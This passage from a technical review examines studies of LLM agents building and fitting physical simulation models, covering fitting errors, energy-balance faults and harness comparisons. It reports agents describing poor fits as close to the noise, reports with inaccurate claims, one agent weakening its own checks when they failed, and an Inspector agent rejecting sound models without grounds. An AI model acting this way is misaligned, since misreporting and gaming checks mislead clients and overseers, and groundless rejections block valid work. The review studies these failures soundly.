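Each agent had a command line, a file editor, Python and the OpenModelica compiler and simulator. It had to build the physics from parts of the Modelica Standard Library, so it couldn't reproduce the curves with a lookup table or a transfer function. It also had general instructions for avoiding two common Modelica errors by looking up component names instead of relying on memory, and by checking that every parameter had a value.

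The agent wrote a model and its own optimisation script, compared the results with the measurements, and decided whether to change the structure, change the fit or stop. It could see the validation experiment but was told not to fit to it. At the end, it submitted the model file with the fitted values, the error on every experiment and a list of its assumptions. Each run was a single attempt without feedback.

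Frochte and Schmidt tested 16 language models, each running in a harness, which is software that gives the model tools and instructions. They call a model together with its harness a configuration. Two Anthropic models ran in Claude Code, three OpenAI models in Codex, and eleven open-weight models in OpenCode. The open-weight models had 28 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters.

The closest earlier work is Wang's *Beyond Executable Models* (2026), a benchmark of 232 Modelica tasks. In its 50 tuning tasks, the agent gets a finished model and only has to find parameter values that produce a specified response. Claude Code with Sonnet 5 passed 36 of them. Unlike agents in these tasks, Frochte and Schmidt's agents also had to choose the model's structure and distinguish modelling errors from measurement noise.

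### Why the pass mark is √2

Frochte and Schmidt judge each model by how large its residual is compared with the noise. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise and $b$ the typical size of the model's own error. If the two are unrelated, their squares add, so the ratio of the root-mean-square residual to the noise is

$$r = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + b^2}}{\sigma} = \sqrt{1 + \left(\frac{b}{\sigma}\right)^2}$$

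If the model's error is as large as the noise, the ratio is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, and Frochte and Schmidt made this the pass mark. In task 1, where position measurements have 3 millimetres of noise, a model may therefore be wrong by about 3 millimetres. A model must pass for every measured quantity in every fitting and validation experiment. The evaluation software runs each model with the exact force, voltage or torque from the original experiment.

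The number of passing runs stays between 84 and 87 for any mark between 1.3 and 1.6. The original task texts included the noise and a request for the errors, but not the mark.

### How many models passed

Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex passed every run on all four tasks. Frochte and Schmidt ran each configuration three to five times per task, and three successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29 per cent on that task. A dozen or more successes each across the four tasks are better evidence that these two configurations are dependable, at least on devices of this kind.

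Seven language models passed none of their runs, and Frochte and Schmidt stopped testing them after three tasks. Some invented component names, replied with a single sentence without using a tool, or saved their files in the wrong place. Others produced working models with large errors. Size alone did not determine success. One of the seven has 428 billion parameters, while Qwen3.8, with 27.8 billion, passed some of its runs.

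The other nine language models completed 138 graded runs:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Passed | 85 |
| Residual too large on the data used for fitting | 40 |
| Residual too large only on the validation data | 6 |
| Submitted file did not contain the fitted values | 2 |
| No model that Frochte and Schmidt could grade | 5 |

These counts don't give a general success rate, because they exclude the seven weakest language models and include extra runs where the first three gave mixed or borderline results. In 40 runs, three quarters of the failures, the agent's model didn't fit even the data used to fit it. The median ratio in these runs was 3.6, which corresponds to a model error about 3.5 times as large as the noise. All 40 came from language models that met the mark on another task. Only six runs had the problem engineers normally worry about, where a model fits its own data but fails on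 new data. Their ratios were between 1.43 and 1.93.

A successful fit can get lost, as happened with the two files that lacked their fitted values. Agents usually fit outside the model file, for example by overriding parameters in the compiled program, and then have to write the results back to the file. In one run on task 1, the language model Hy4 reported values within 0.1 per cent of the true ones, but the submitted file still contained the start values. The file's residual was 750 times the noise, which running it once more would have revealed.

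### How a late force becomes a wrong mass

In tasks 1 and 2, many of the failed fits gave nearly the same wrong values. Eight runs by three language models underestimated the mass in task 1 by 1.04 to 1.06 per cent. In task 2, eight runs by language models from four companies underestimated the sled's mass by 2.5 to 2.6 per cent. Two of these estimates agreed to four significant figures, although one came from a language model with 27.8 billion parameters and the other from one with 1.6 trillion.

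The cause is how the agents filled in the force between samples. The data list one value every 50 milliseconds, but a simulation needs the force at every moment. When the force in task 1 switches on, one sample is 0 and the next is 5 N. All 16 runs joined the samples with straight lines, which turns the jump into a ramp. The real force switched at the start of the interval, so the simulated force arrives 25 milliseconds late on average. It also ends 25 milliseconds late, which delays the whole motion.

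This matters because the mass is moving at nearly 1 metre per second when the force ends. A delay of 25 milliseconds puts the simulated mass about 24 millimetres behind the real one, which is eight times the noise. The optimiser can't apply the force earlier because the timing isn't one of its parameters, but it can make the simulated mass lighter, so that it oscillates faster and catches up.

A simplified calculation gives the size of this error. The oscillation in task 1 takes about 3.1 seconds per cycle, and its amplitude decays as $e^{-0.2t}$, with $t$ in seconds. If the model runs faster by a fraction $\varepsilon$, it makes up $\varepsilon t$ seconds of the delay by time $t$. The timing error matters less as the motion dies away, so least squares chooses $\varepsilon$ to minimise

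$$\int_0^\infty e^{-0.4t}\,(0.025 - \varepsilon t)^2\,dt$$

The minimum is at $\varepsilon = 0.005$, so the model should oscillate half a per cent too fast. Frequency is proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so the fitted mass should be 1 per cent too low, which is almost exactly what the agents found. The simulated mass lags at first, catches up after about five seconds and then runs slightly ahead. Frochte and Schmidt confirmed the explanation by fitting the correct structure to the data with the same interpolated force, which gave a mass 1.05 per cent too low.

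The wrong mass can't fully compensate for the delay. With the interpolated force, even the true parameter values give a ratio of at least 2.1 on the first fitting experiment of task 1. In the simplified calculation, the lighter mass removes half of the squared timing error, which would lower the ratio to about 1.6, still above the threshold. In task 2, the optimiser could also adjust friction. In the eight runs, it set the dry friction about 2.5 per cent too low and the friction that grows with speed about 6 per cent too high.

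A mass error of 1 per cent greatly changes the motion in the validation experiment for task 1, because the experiment drives the mass at 0.3 Hz, close to its natural frequency of 0.32 Hz. The eight models had a ratio of 1.86 on the fitting data and about 12 on the validation data. An engineer who uses such a model to keep a machine away from resonance needs an accurate value for the mass.

More measurements at the same rate would not help. In *Consistency Analysis of the Simplified Refined Instrumental Variable Method for Continuous-time Systems*, Pan, González and colleagues (2019) proved that one widely used method of fitting linear models generally settles on wrong values, however many samples there are, if the model's input differs from the real input between samples. They also simulated a system much like the mass on a spring, in which the real input jumped but the model joined the input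 samples with straight lines. As the number of samples rose from 50 to 200,000, the estimates clustered more tightly around the wrong values. Faster sampling does reduce the error. In the simplified calculation for task 1, sampling every 10 milliseconds would cut the mass error to 0.2 per cent.

The mistake is easy to make in Modelica. The standard block for reading a recorded signal joins the points with straight lines by default, according to the Modelica Association's *CombiTimeTable* documentation. To represent a jump, the user has to choose constant segments or enter the same time twice with different values. The agent must also work out when the jump happened, because the task doesn't give the switching times. The task does specify the kind of input each experiment uses, so an agent could describe the force as a pulse and estimate its start and end.

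To see how common the error was, Frochte and Schmidt had two language models read the agents' work on tasks 1 and 2 without knowing which runs had passed. Agents used plain linear interpolation in 17 of the 22 runs with poor fits and in none of the 38 successful runs. They looked for patterns in the residuals more often in the runs with poor fits (19 of 22) than in the successful ones (16 of 38). Many of the agents that failed had evidently noticed that something was wrong but had not traced it to the force.

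This explanation covers at most 17 of the 40 poor fits. Another 18 were on tasks 3 and 4, where nobody made the same comparison.

Comparing several independently generated models, as Gerstmayr and colleagues suggest for mechanisms, would not have exposed the error, because the models agreed on the wrong mass. It is safer to specify in advance how the input is handled. *ASPIRE* (Derner, Kubalík and Babuška, 2026) describes a system that does this. Its agents find equations for real devices from measurements, but the harness computes all the predictions for the evaluation. By default, it holds the input to a continuous-time model constant between samples, and the agents can see this rule and fit their models accordingly. One of the test devices is a motor-driven disc whose voltage jumps at random between two values, so the handling of jumps matters there too.

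### What the agents wrote about their poor fits

The agents had the information to recognise a poor fit. They knew the noise, had calculated their own errors and only had to divide one by the other. Frochte and Schmidt had two language models classify the reports on the 40 poor fits according to fixed rules, and settled the five disagreements themselves. One run broke off before the agent had declared its work complete. The other 39 reports stated an error for every fitting experiment, and in 38 of them the agent's own figures were above the later pass mark:

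| What the report said about the fit | Runs |
|---|---|
| Mentioned a residual above the noise or a limitation of the model | 23 |
| Described the fit as close to the noise, although its own figures were above the mark | 11 |
| Gave the figures without judging them | 4 |
| Gave figures below the mark that the submitted file did not reproduce | 1 |

One agent reported a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 0.858 amperes where the noise was 0.5 amperes, a ratio of 1.72, and concluded that "all RMSE values sit at or just above the noise floor". Agents that mentioned a problem often blamed the noise or the limited choice of library components. Other agents met the target with the same data and library, so neither explanation can be right.

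A client who reads only the conclusion of such a report could be misled in 11 of these cases. The figures were nearly always good enough to reveal the problem, so a simple program could have checked them.

Derner and colleagues also compared their agents' reports with the recorded work, examining the recommended model from each of 30 runs with GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude Code made the first assessment and the researchers checked it. In all 30 runs, the submitted parameter values matched what the agent's script computed. Nine reports contained an inaccurate or unsupported claim about how the agent had chosen the model's structure, such as giving two steps in the wrong order.

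In one model of a fermenter, a parameter that the agent described as fitted was exactly at the upper limit of its allowed range, 0.5 per second. The agent had set this limit to keep the numerical integration stable with 5-second steps. The value therefore partly reflects the solver's settings and can't be treated as a measured property of the fermenter. The agent disclosed this among the model's limitations, but someone who read only the parameter list would miss it.

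### What changed when the task stated the pass mark

Frochte and Schmidt then tested whether the agents would do better if they knew the mark. They chose three combinations of language model and task in which most of the earlier runs had ended with a poor fit: Sonnet 5 on tasks 1 and 2, and Qwen3.8 on task 2. Some agents received the original text again. Others also learned that every error had to be at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the noise. A third group received the same mark with instructions to compare every error with it, repair the model if necessary, and say so if the final model still missed it. The table gives the number of successful runs:

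| Language model and task | Original text | Pass mark stated | Pass mark and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, task 1 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Sonnet 5, task 2 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8, task 2 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Total | 0 of 9 | 5 of 11 | 8 of 13 |

With the mark in the task, 13 of 24 runs succeeded, compared with none of the nine controls, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. It also can't come from choosing combinations that had done badly before and would have improved anyway, because the controls ran during the same period. The choice does limit how far the result applies, because these cases had a known and correctable mistake, and a stated mark might help less where the agents fail for other reasons.

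The reports improved more consistently than the models. The agent compared its errors with the mark in 23 of the 24 runs, and the other run ended without a report. No agent described a fit above the mark as close to the noise, but four of the nine controls did.

An agent can know that its fit is poor without knowing why. Every successful run reconstructed the force by a method other than linear interpolation. In six of Sonnet 5's runs on task 2, the error stayed above the threshold even on the data used for fitting, and four of those runs had the same wrong mass seen earlier. Sonnet 5 disclosed the poor fit in all six reports, which is still much better for a client than a poor model with a reassuring report.

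The harness can also track such requirements. Wang's harness, Pufibara, has the agent keep a list of everything the model must do and links each simulation result to the version of the model that produced it. When the model changes, the agent has to collect the evidence again. This should help prevent mistakes like the two files that lacked their fitted values.

Using Sonnet 5, Wang compared Pufibara with Claude Code on 38 difficult tasks that ask for a new model. Claude Code submitted 21 models that ran but behaved wrongly, and Pufibara submitted four. But across all 50 generation tasks, Pufibara produced only six more correct models than Claude Code, 32 compared with 26. Many of the silent errors therefore seem to have become visible failures, such as a model that didn't run or that the agent never submitted. Each harness attempted each task only once, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

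### When fitting recovered the true values

When the agents got the structure and the input right, fitting worked very well. In 76 of the 85 successful runs, all the parameters that Frochte and Schmidt checked were within 1 per cent of the true values in task 1 and mostly within 2 to 5 per cent in the others. They allowed a factor of three for the inductance, which was barely visible in the data, and where the experiments determined only a combination of parameters, they checked that combination instead. In 13 of these runs, the agent had rounded its results and happened to get the exact values because the true values are round numbers.

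The other nine successful models all simulated the drive train, and each lacked a direct counterpart to at least one of the parameters. One of them met the pass mark even though its simulated drive train produces more energy than it draws.

The outcome is better than for the cooling body with the wrong heat capacity, because most of these experiments allow each parameter to be determined separately. In task 1, the final position under a constant force gives the spring's stiffness, the frequency then gives the mass, and the decay gives the damping. An agent could start with a badly wrong value for any of the three and still recover the right one.

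Frochte and Schmidt tested the 85 successful models on five further experiments that no agent had seen, and 77 succeeded again. The other eight failed because of the motor's inductance or the sled's static friction, the parameters that the original experiments determined most weakly.

The agent also needs to know enough about the device to choose a structure whose parameters have a physical meaning. Derner and colleagues repeated each of their tasks without telling the agent what the device was. The errors on new data hardly changed, and for the fermenter they averaged 0.0232 bar with a description and 0.0225 bar without one. But all five fermenter models built with a description balanced the air flowing in and out and had about six fitted parameters, while all five built without one were polynomials with about 19. Fitting made both kinds accurate, but an engineer can adjust only the air-balance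 models to predict the effect of a larger outlet valve.

When the input is wrong, fitting moves the error into parameters that were otherwise easy to determine. Frochte and Schmidt showed this with the sled. They restarted the optimisation from values typical of the eight wrong fits, with the same model structure and measurements but with the force that had actually acted. Two optimisers both returned to the true values. The sum of squared residuals, in units of the noise variance, fell from 15,902 to 1,461. Noise alone would leave about 1,500, or one for each measurement.

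An agent might respond to such a residual by adding a component to the model, but here that could only hide the delay better. Fitting the mass separately to the pulse and to the sine wave would be a good test. Straight lines between samples 50 milliseconds apart follow a slow sine wave almost perfectly, so the sine wave would give nearly the right mass, while the pulse would give one that is too low. The mass can't depend on the shape of the force, so the disagreement would be a reason to check the input.

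## A drive train that creates energy and a real switching magnet: what a good fit can hide

The wrong mass in the sled model left a residual well above the noise, but other errors barely raise it above the noise. One of the 85 successful models in the tests by Frochte and Schmidt reproduces the current and speed of the battery-driven drive train almost perfectly, with a residual of 1.03 times the noise in every experiment. It also passed the five experiments that no agent had seen. Yet in the 20-second first experiment, its motor takes in 32.9 kilojoules of electrical energy and delivers 62.1 kilojoules of mechanical energy.

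### How one constant became two

When a DC motor turns at an angular speed $\omega$, it induces a voltage $k_e\omega$ that opposes the supply. A current $i$ through the motor produces a torque $k_t i$. In a motor with permanent magnets, $k_e$ and $k_t$ are the same physical quantity, so the Modelica component for converting between electrical and mechanical power has a single constant. An agent running Qwen3.8 instead built the conversion from a voltage source, a torque source and two gain blocks, all of which the task allowed, and fitted the two gains separately. The fit returned $k_e = 0.614$ and $k_t = 1.158$.

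Let $U$ be the battery voltage, $R$ the resistance, $L$ the inductance, $J$ the inertia and $\tau$ the combined torque of friction and brake. In slightly simplified form, the model's equations are

$$L\,\frac{di}{dt} = U - R\,i - k_e\,\omega, \qquad J\,\frac{d\omega}{dt} = k_t\,i - \tau$$

Multiplying the first equation by any number $s$ gives

$$(sL)\,\frac{di}{dt} = (sU) - (sR)\,i - (sk_e)\,\omega$$

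A motor with half the inductance, resistance and $k_e$, on half the voltage, draws exactly the same current and runs at exactly the same speed. The slow fall in battery voltage during long runs doesn't distinguish the two versions either, because it depends on how much charge has left the battery, which is the same in both. A fit can therefore scale the whole voltage curve.

The second equation contains none of the scaled quantities. The experiments apply a known brake torque, so the measurements determine $k_t$. In a correct model $k_e$ has the same value, so $s$ must be 1. Once the agent had split the constant into separate $k_t$ and $k_e$, $s$ was no longer structurally identifiable from current and speed, and the fit ended at $s \approx 0.53$.

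The electrical power entering the conversion is $k_e\,\omega\,i$, and the mechanical power leaving it is $k_t\,i\,\omega$. The mechanical power is therefore always $k_t/k_e$, or 1.89, times the electrical power. An engineer who used this model to choose a battery would underestimate the energy drawn from it by about 47 per cent, because the current is right but the battery voltage is too low by that percentage.

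### Two ways to find the error

A data sheet would reveal the fault, because the model's battery voltage, resistance and inductance are all about 1.87 times too low. A single reading of the battery voltage would do the same. A power balance needs no further data at all. In any device, the incoming power must equal the outgoing power plus losses and the change in stored energy $E$:

$$P_{\text{in}} = P_{\text{out}} + P_{\text{loss}} + \frac{dE}{dt}$$

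The conversion inside the motor neither stores nor loses energy, so the electrical power going in must equal the mechanical power coming out. Frochte and Schmidt simulated each model and rejected it if the two powers differed by more than 1 per cent.

In these tests, only one of the 68 models with such a converter had the fault. Sixty-four used the library component, which guarantees the balance. Qwen3.8, the smallest language model that passed any run, wrote the other four and rebuilt the conversion in each. Three of those four avoided the fault by using one constant for both directions.

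The researchers added the power balance check only after they had found this model, so the earlier checks may have missed other violations. They then examined all 162 models that followed the rules and listed every place where energy could enter unnoticed. They found one more violation, of about 0.01 per cent of the mechanical work, in a model of the magnet.

Replacing the two gains with one shared constant repairs the model's structure, and fitting can then complete the correction. The brake torque determines the constant, which sets the scale of the voltage, resistance and inductance.

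### Thirteen assemblies and two kinds of friction

Twenty-seven models of the drive train passed, using at least thirteen different sets of components. Some represent the battery as a capacitor, others as a stack of cells or a table of voltages. Some treat the motor's rotor and the load as one inertia, others as two. A fixed-ratio gear links the rotor and the load, so no measurement of current or speed can show how the inertia divides between them. As with friction on two linked parts, the division matters only when someone redesigns the rotor or the load. A benchmark that required the same components as the reference model would reject many models that are just as good.

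The passing models also differ in how they represent friction. The reference model has viscous friction, which grows with speed, but several agents chose a constant friction torque. In three runs, with language models from three different companies, this constant was about 17.4 newton-metres at the output shaft. After start-up, the speed stays within 15 per cent of its average in every experiment. The viscous torque therefore varies by less than 3 newton-metres, between 14 and 17, while the brake applies between 50 and 600, so a constant is a very good approximation.

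Frochte and Schmidt fitted both kinds of friction to the same data, and both fits stayed within 1.03 times the noise. Viscous friction fits better: with constant friction, the sum of squared residuals, in units of the noise variance, is about 300 higher over 14,006 measurements. Statistically, this is overwhelming evidence for viscous friction, but constant friction raises the root-mean-square residual by only about 1 per cent, and the pass mark allows 41 per cent. An agent could fit both versions and choose the better one. This would work for simulated data, but with a real drive train, small effects missing from both versions could easily cause a 1 per cent difference.

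The choice between viscous and constant friction matters at low speed. At half the usual speed, viscous friction falls to about 8 newton-metres, while constant friction stays at 17. Heavier braking didn't distinguish the two versions until the load nearly stopped the drive, at about four times the current in the original experiments. Disconnecting the battery and letting the drive coast to a stop should distinguish them more easily, because the speed would fall exponentially with viscous friction and in a straight line with constant friction.

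### Testing the models on altered devices

Frochte and Schmidt tested how well the models carry over to a changed device by raising one parameter by half in three of their simulated devices. The parameter was the mass or the spring's stiffness for the mass on a spring and the sled, and the inertia or the electrical resistance for the motor. They made the same change in every passing model, without refitting it, and compared its output with that of the altered device.

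They also fitted black-box models to the original data. One type was a linear model with up to six internal states, and the other added a small neural network to it. The table shows how many of the agents' models stayed within the limit of $\sqrt{2}$, and the range of each group's largest residuals in units of the noise:

| Device | Agents' models within the limit | Agents' models, largest residuals | Black-box models, largest residuals |
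|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 19 of 19 | 1.05–1.11 | 274–387 |
| Sled on a spring | 6 of 19 | 1.01–4.9 | 392–1,474 |
| Motor with flywheel | 20 of 20 | 1.06–1.17 | 206–207 |

The black-box model of the mass on a spring was excellent before the mass was changed. Its residual was 1.02 times the noise on the fitting data and 1.15 times on the validation data, and it passed all five further experiments. Raising the mass by half lowers the natural frequency by 18 per cent, but the model still oscillates at the old frequency because it has no parameter for the mass.

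The comparison is somewhat one-sided because the agents' models received the new value and the black-box models didn't. The linear model predicted both altered devices to within 1.13 times the noise when the researchers converted its coefficients into a mass, a stiffness and a damping value. They could do this because the model happened to have as many internal states as the device. The conversion also requires knowing the physical equations, which a black-box model is supposed to make unnecessary.

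The sled models did worse because the fitting data contain only three levels of force, which is too few to fully determine the friction law. Eleven of the 13 failures exceeded the limit only narrowly, in a single experiment.

Larger inputs caused much larger errors in some models. When Frochte and Schmidt tripled the force on the original sled, some models still matched it to within the noise, while the worst had a residual 1,035 times the noise. For the motor, the error at triple the voltage depended on the inductance, which the data had barely determined. Models with the right inductance stayed at or below 1.35 times the noise, while one with half the right value reached 6.3 times. All these models had passed the same tests, so passing them is little evidence of accuracy far outside the measured range.

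### A real magnet without a reference model

The fifth device in the study is a real electromagnet. A current through its coil pulls a flat iron plate, the armature, against a spring until the air gap closes, which can take as little as a millisecond. When the current stops, the spring pushes the armature back. The agents received laboratory measurements of position, speed and current from three experiments, one with a controlled voltage of 6 volts and two with controlled currents of 4 and 8 amperes. They were not supposed to use the 8-ampere experiment for fitting. The magnet has no reference model, so the person who built it assessed the results.

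A limit on the residual works poorly for such a device. The measured curves have very steep edges, and shifting an edge by a tenth of a millisecond produces a large residual even if the rest of the curve is right. The armature can cause such a shift by bouncing after an off-centre impact, which no simple model is likely to predict. Frochte and Schmidt therefore compared nine features of the curves:

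| Feature | 6 V | 4 A | 8 A | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing time, ms | 3.90 | 2.64 | 1.06 | ±20% |
| Release time, ms | – | 1.68 | 1.76 | ±25% |
| Steady current, A | 6.82 | – | – | ±5% |
| Highest closing speed, m/s | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.68 | ±30% |

Fourteen of 35 runs produced a model with all nine features within tolerance. GPT-5.6 Terra and Hy4 did so in all three of their runs, while Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in none. Only one run met a residual limit based on timing errors of 0.1 milliseconds, and it did so narrowly.

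The feature list is lenient. The builder rated the simulated curves of 28 models on 30 criteria without knowing which language model had produced them, and five of the seven models rated "not good" had passed the list. Models that missed more features did generally get worse ratings, so the list measures roughly the right thing. Checking the parameters against independent values was even less selective, and 25 of the 29 valid models passed. This check covers the coil's number of turns and resistance, the spring and the moving mass, but not the shape of the magnetic circuit, which largely determines the force.

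### What a fuller briefing changed

The original task text gave the outer dimensions of the iron yoke and a magnetisation curve, which describes how strongly the iron responds to a magnetic field. The curve covered only weak fields, up to 1 kiloampere per metre. The builder then wrote the kind of briefing that a company would send to an engineering office. It added a cutaway drawing with one stated length, a magnetisation curve up to 60 kiloamperes per metre, where the iron is practically saturated, and the indicators used to judge the model. Four language models received it:

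| Language model | Passed with original text | Passed with briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 |

Together they passed 8 of 18 runs with the original text and 9 of 18 with the briefing, so the extra information hardly changed the overall pass rate. It did help Qwen3.8 produce models that the evaluation software could run. The software couldn't run any of the three Qwen3.8 wrote from the original text; one, for example, had no output connector. It could run all five written from the briefing, although each missed between two and five features.

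Qwen3.8 also produced a usable file in all three runs with a list of dimensions instead of the drawing, so the drawing wasn't the reason. With only the longer magnetisation curve added to the original text, it produced usable files in nine of 14 runs. These extra runs used a different provider of the same language model, which may have affected the comparison with the original text.

The drawing had a different benefit, which the pass counts don't reflect. Opus 5 had previously fitted some of the magnet's dimensions to the measurements. When given the drawing, it read those dimensions from it instead, and four of its five models had a pole radius within 1 per cent of the measured value.

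### Two magnet models with the same behaviour

Two models made from the original text, one by Opus 5 and one by Kimi K3, show why the dimensions matter. The builder rated both "good" or "reasonable" on 29 of 30 criteria and judged the difference in their behaviour to be within the uncertainty. After reading the files, however, the builder would adapt the Opus model to a magnet with a new geometry but would have to refit the Kimi model.

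The Opus model represents the yoke, the poles and the armature as separate parts with real dimensions. The magnet's inner and outer poles have radii of 4.9 and 11.5 millimetres, and the model uses 5.35 and 11.67. The Kimi model has only one pole, with a radius of 4.17 millimetres. It also uses a width of 68 millimetres to describe the magnetic field at the edge of the gap, although nothing in the device corresponds to that width, and it counts twice the small gap that remains when the magnet is closed.

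If the next version of the magnet had a wider outer pole, an engineer could enter the new radius in the Opus model. The Kimi model has no outer pole, so the engineer would have to measure the finished magnet to find out which fitted numbers should change and by how much.

A simulation model written by DeepSeek V4 Pro shows more clearly how a fitted number can stand in for missing physics. Changing magnetic fields induce eddy currents in the iron, which waste energy and delay the build-up of force. The model leaves out eddy currents, so the agent added a mechanical damper of 49.7 newton-seconds per metre and stated in its comments that the damper stood in for them. At a closing speed of 1 metre per second, the damper holds the armature back with about 50 newtons. But it acts only while the armature moves, whereas eddy currents also delay the force before the armature starts to move. If a new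 design used iron with weaker eddy currents, the model would give no way to calculate how much to reduce the damping.

The builder read seven models in this way and considered two of them, both by Opus 5, adaptable and a third partly so. This is one expert's judgement, and nobody has yet built a magnet with a different geometry and tested whether the adapted Opus model predicts its behaviour correctly.

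### Nine physical checks on material laws

An expert's reading takes time, so it would be useful if a second language model could do part of the work. Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models*, tested this on material laws, which give the stress in a material for any deformation. One agent, the Creator, writes a Python program containing a small neural network, and the program fits the network to measured stresses. A second agent, the Inspector, reads the program and checks it against nine physical constraints:

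| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Thermodynamic consistency | Deforming an elastic material and returning it to its original shape takes no net work |
| Symmetric stress | Stresses exert no net turning force on a small piece of material |
| Objectivity | Rotating a deformed specimen doesn't change its stored energy |
| Material symmetry | A material without a preferred direction responds the same way in every direction |
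| Polyconvexity | The energy function has a mathematical shape that guarantees stability |
| Growth condition | Compressing the material to zero volume or expanding it without limit takes infinite energy |
| Energy normalisation | The undeformed material stores no energy |
| Stress normalisation | The undeformed material is free of stress |
| Non-negative energy | No deformation gives the material less energy than it has when undeformed |

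The growth condition holds automatically here because the study treats all its materials as incompressible.

The first constraint plays the same role as the motor's single constant. The network calculates only the stored energy, and the program derives every component of the stress from that one function. A program that fitted each component separately could match the measured stresses and still create energy over a cycle of deformation.

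To find out whether the Inspector was right, Tacke and colleagues also tested every finished model numerically. For thermodynamic consistency, software takes the simulated material through a closed loop of deformations in many small steps, adds up the work $\delta W_k$ in each step, and requires

$$\frac{\left|\sum_k \delta W_k\right|}{\sum_k \left|\delta W_k\right|} \le 0.01$$

Other tests rotate the specimen or calculate the energy of dozens of deformed states. Failing a test proves that the model has a fault, but passing doesn't rule one out, because the software checks only some of the possible states.

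The study covers human brain tissue, pig skin, real rubber and a simulated rubber-like material, with 120 finished models for each combination of agents. These percentages passed all the numerical tests:

| Language model | Creator alone | With Inspector | With Inspector that can run the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90 | 95 | 93 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47 | 60 | 83 |

Tacke and colleagues conclude that the second agent makes the process more trustworthy, but the evidence for this is weak for Claude Opus 4.7. Its Inspector rejected some models without running tests, and 97 per cent of those had no detectable fault. Tacke and colleagues regard this as welcome caution, but an Inspector can't have removed many faulty models if its objections were nearly always unfounded. The gain from 90 to 95 per cent is only six models and may be due to chance.

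Kimi K2.5 gained most when its Inspector could run the numerical tests. The researchers told the Inspector to use them only when it was unsure, because they wanted to measure what the language models themselves understood. An engineer doesn't need this limit and can run every test on every model. Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes skipped a test because it was wrongly confident, and automatic testing would prevent that.

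A model can also satisfy all nine physical constraints and fit the measurements badly, so it has to pass both kinds of test. The best Opus model of brain tissue passed every numerical test but explained only 45 per cent of the variation in the measured tension, while an expert's model explained 96 per cent. The researchers had required the agents to describe deformation with quantities that suit brain tissue poorly, and expert models with the same restriction have similar difficulties. For pig skin, where no such problem is known, the best Opus model explained an average of 90 per cent of the variation and the expert's model 83 per cent.

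### A vendor's comparison of two harnesses

The software company JuliaHub sells Dyad, a modelling language with its own agent, whose harness makes it derive, simulate and verify a model. JuliaHub's *The Best AI Models Fail at Physics* (2026) compares this agent with Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.8 in both. The agents attempted four physics problems, and software compared their simulated curves with hidden reference solutions. The Dyad agent scored 0.899 and Claude Code 0.533, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives harder problems more weight. JuliaHub was testing its own product, and its *Why the Agent Harness Matters For Physical AI* (2026) calls the test an internal evaluation.

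The report gives inconsistent trial counts. It lists twelve trials per problem for each harness, 96 in total, but also says that the Dyad agent passed 11 of 12 trials and Claude Code 7 of 12. Scores for individual problems, such as 0.333 and 0.667, fit three trials per problem, as does a remark that the Dyad agent failed "one of three trials" on the hardest one. JuliaHub's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Fable 5 for Physical AI, which performs best?*, an earlier test with the same four problems, also used three trials per problem. The total is probably 24.

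With 24 trials, the pass rates mean 11 successes for the Dyad agent against 7 for Claude Code, which could be due to chance. With 96 trials, the same rates would mean 44 against 28, which would be strong evidence. The whole gap comes from the two hardest problems, where the Dyad agent passed five of six trials and Claude Code passed one. JuliaHub also took the problems from its own internal evaluations, which it may have used while developing the agent.

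Independent evidence suggests that a vendor's harness isn't better in general. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 ordinary programming tasks, both in Anthropic's own harness and in a neutral one. The model solved 48.8 per cent of the tasks in Anthropic's harness and 50.0 per cent in the neutral one. Anthropic's harness did worse on the 61 tasks involving existing code repositories and much better on the 19 from programming contests, so a small selection of tasks can favour either harness. None of the tasks involved physical modelling, so the results don't rule out an advantage for specialised tools there.

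JuliaHub's observations about checking are more useful than its scores. Claude Code sometimes weakened its own checks when they failed, or submitted a guess. The same language model got the physics right when the target was a physical invariant that the agent couldn't edit. This is a good reason to keep checks outside the agent's control, as the expert's tests for reacting gases were.

Checking an invariant can still miss an error that leads to another physically possible state. In the earlier test, one task specified a component of a fast particle's four-velocity, which is its ordinary velocity multiplied by a factor that grows as the particle approaches the speed of light. GPT-5.6 Sol used the number as the ordinary velocity, which gave the particle 27 per cent too much momentum in that direction. It then checked a relativistic invariant, which held exactly because every possible velocity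 satisfies it. Only a comparison with the number in the task would have revealed the mistake.

Claude Fable 5 tested one of its checks by reversing the sign of a field component. The check's residual rose from 0.066 to 2.0, so the check could detect that kind of error. Engineers can test a power balance check the same way, by changing one of the motor's two constants and seeing whether the check fails.

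*Assessment of the Dyad Agentic Modeling Language in Process Systems Engineering* compares Dyad with ChatGPT 5.1 and Gemini 3 on tasks involving the growth of crystals from a solution. In one task, Dyad built, fitted and revised a model of potassium sulfate crystals growing and dissolving. It reduced the average percentage error from over 100 to below 50 per cent, which is still large. In another, it estimated the concentration of paracetamol from infrared measurements, with a calibration that explained more than 98 per cent of the variation. In a third, it designed a controller that needed less than 7 seconds for each decision.

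ChatGPT and Gemini mostly gave general suggestions and rough parameter values, and neither produced a calibrated model. Dyad's agents had optimisation routines and existing physical models to work with, so Dyad's lead may come largely from these tools. Near equilibrium, where crystal growth and dissolution should balance, Dyad's model settled into a physically consistent steady state, while alternative models kept drifting. An engineer can check this without new measurements by starting the simulation at equilibrium and seeing whether it stays there.

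## Homes, rivers and test worlds: whether the language model or a numerical method should do the fitting

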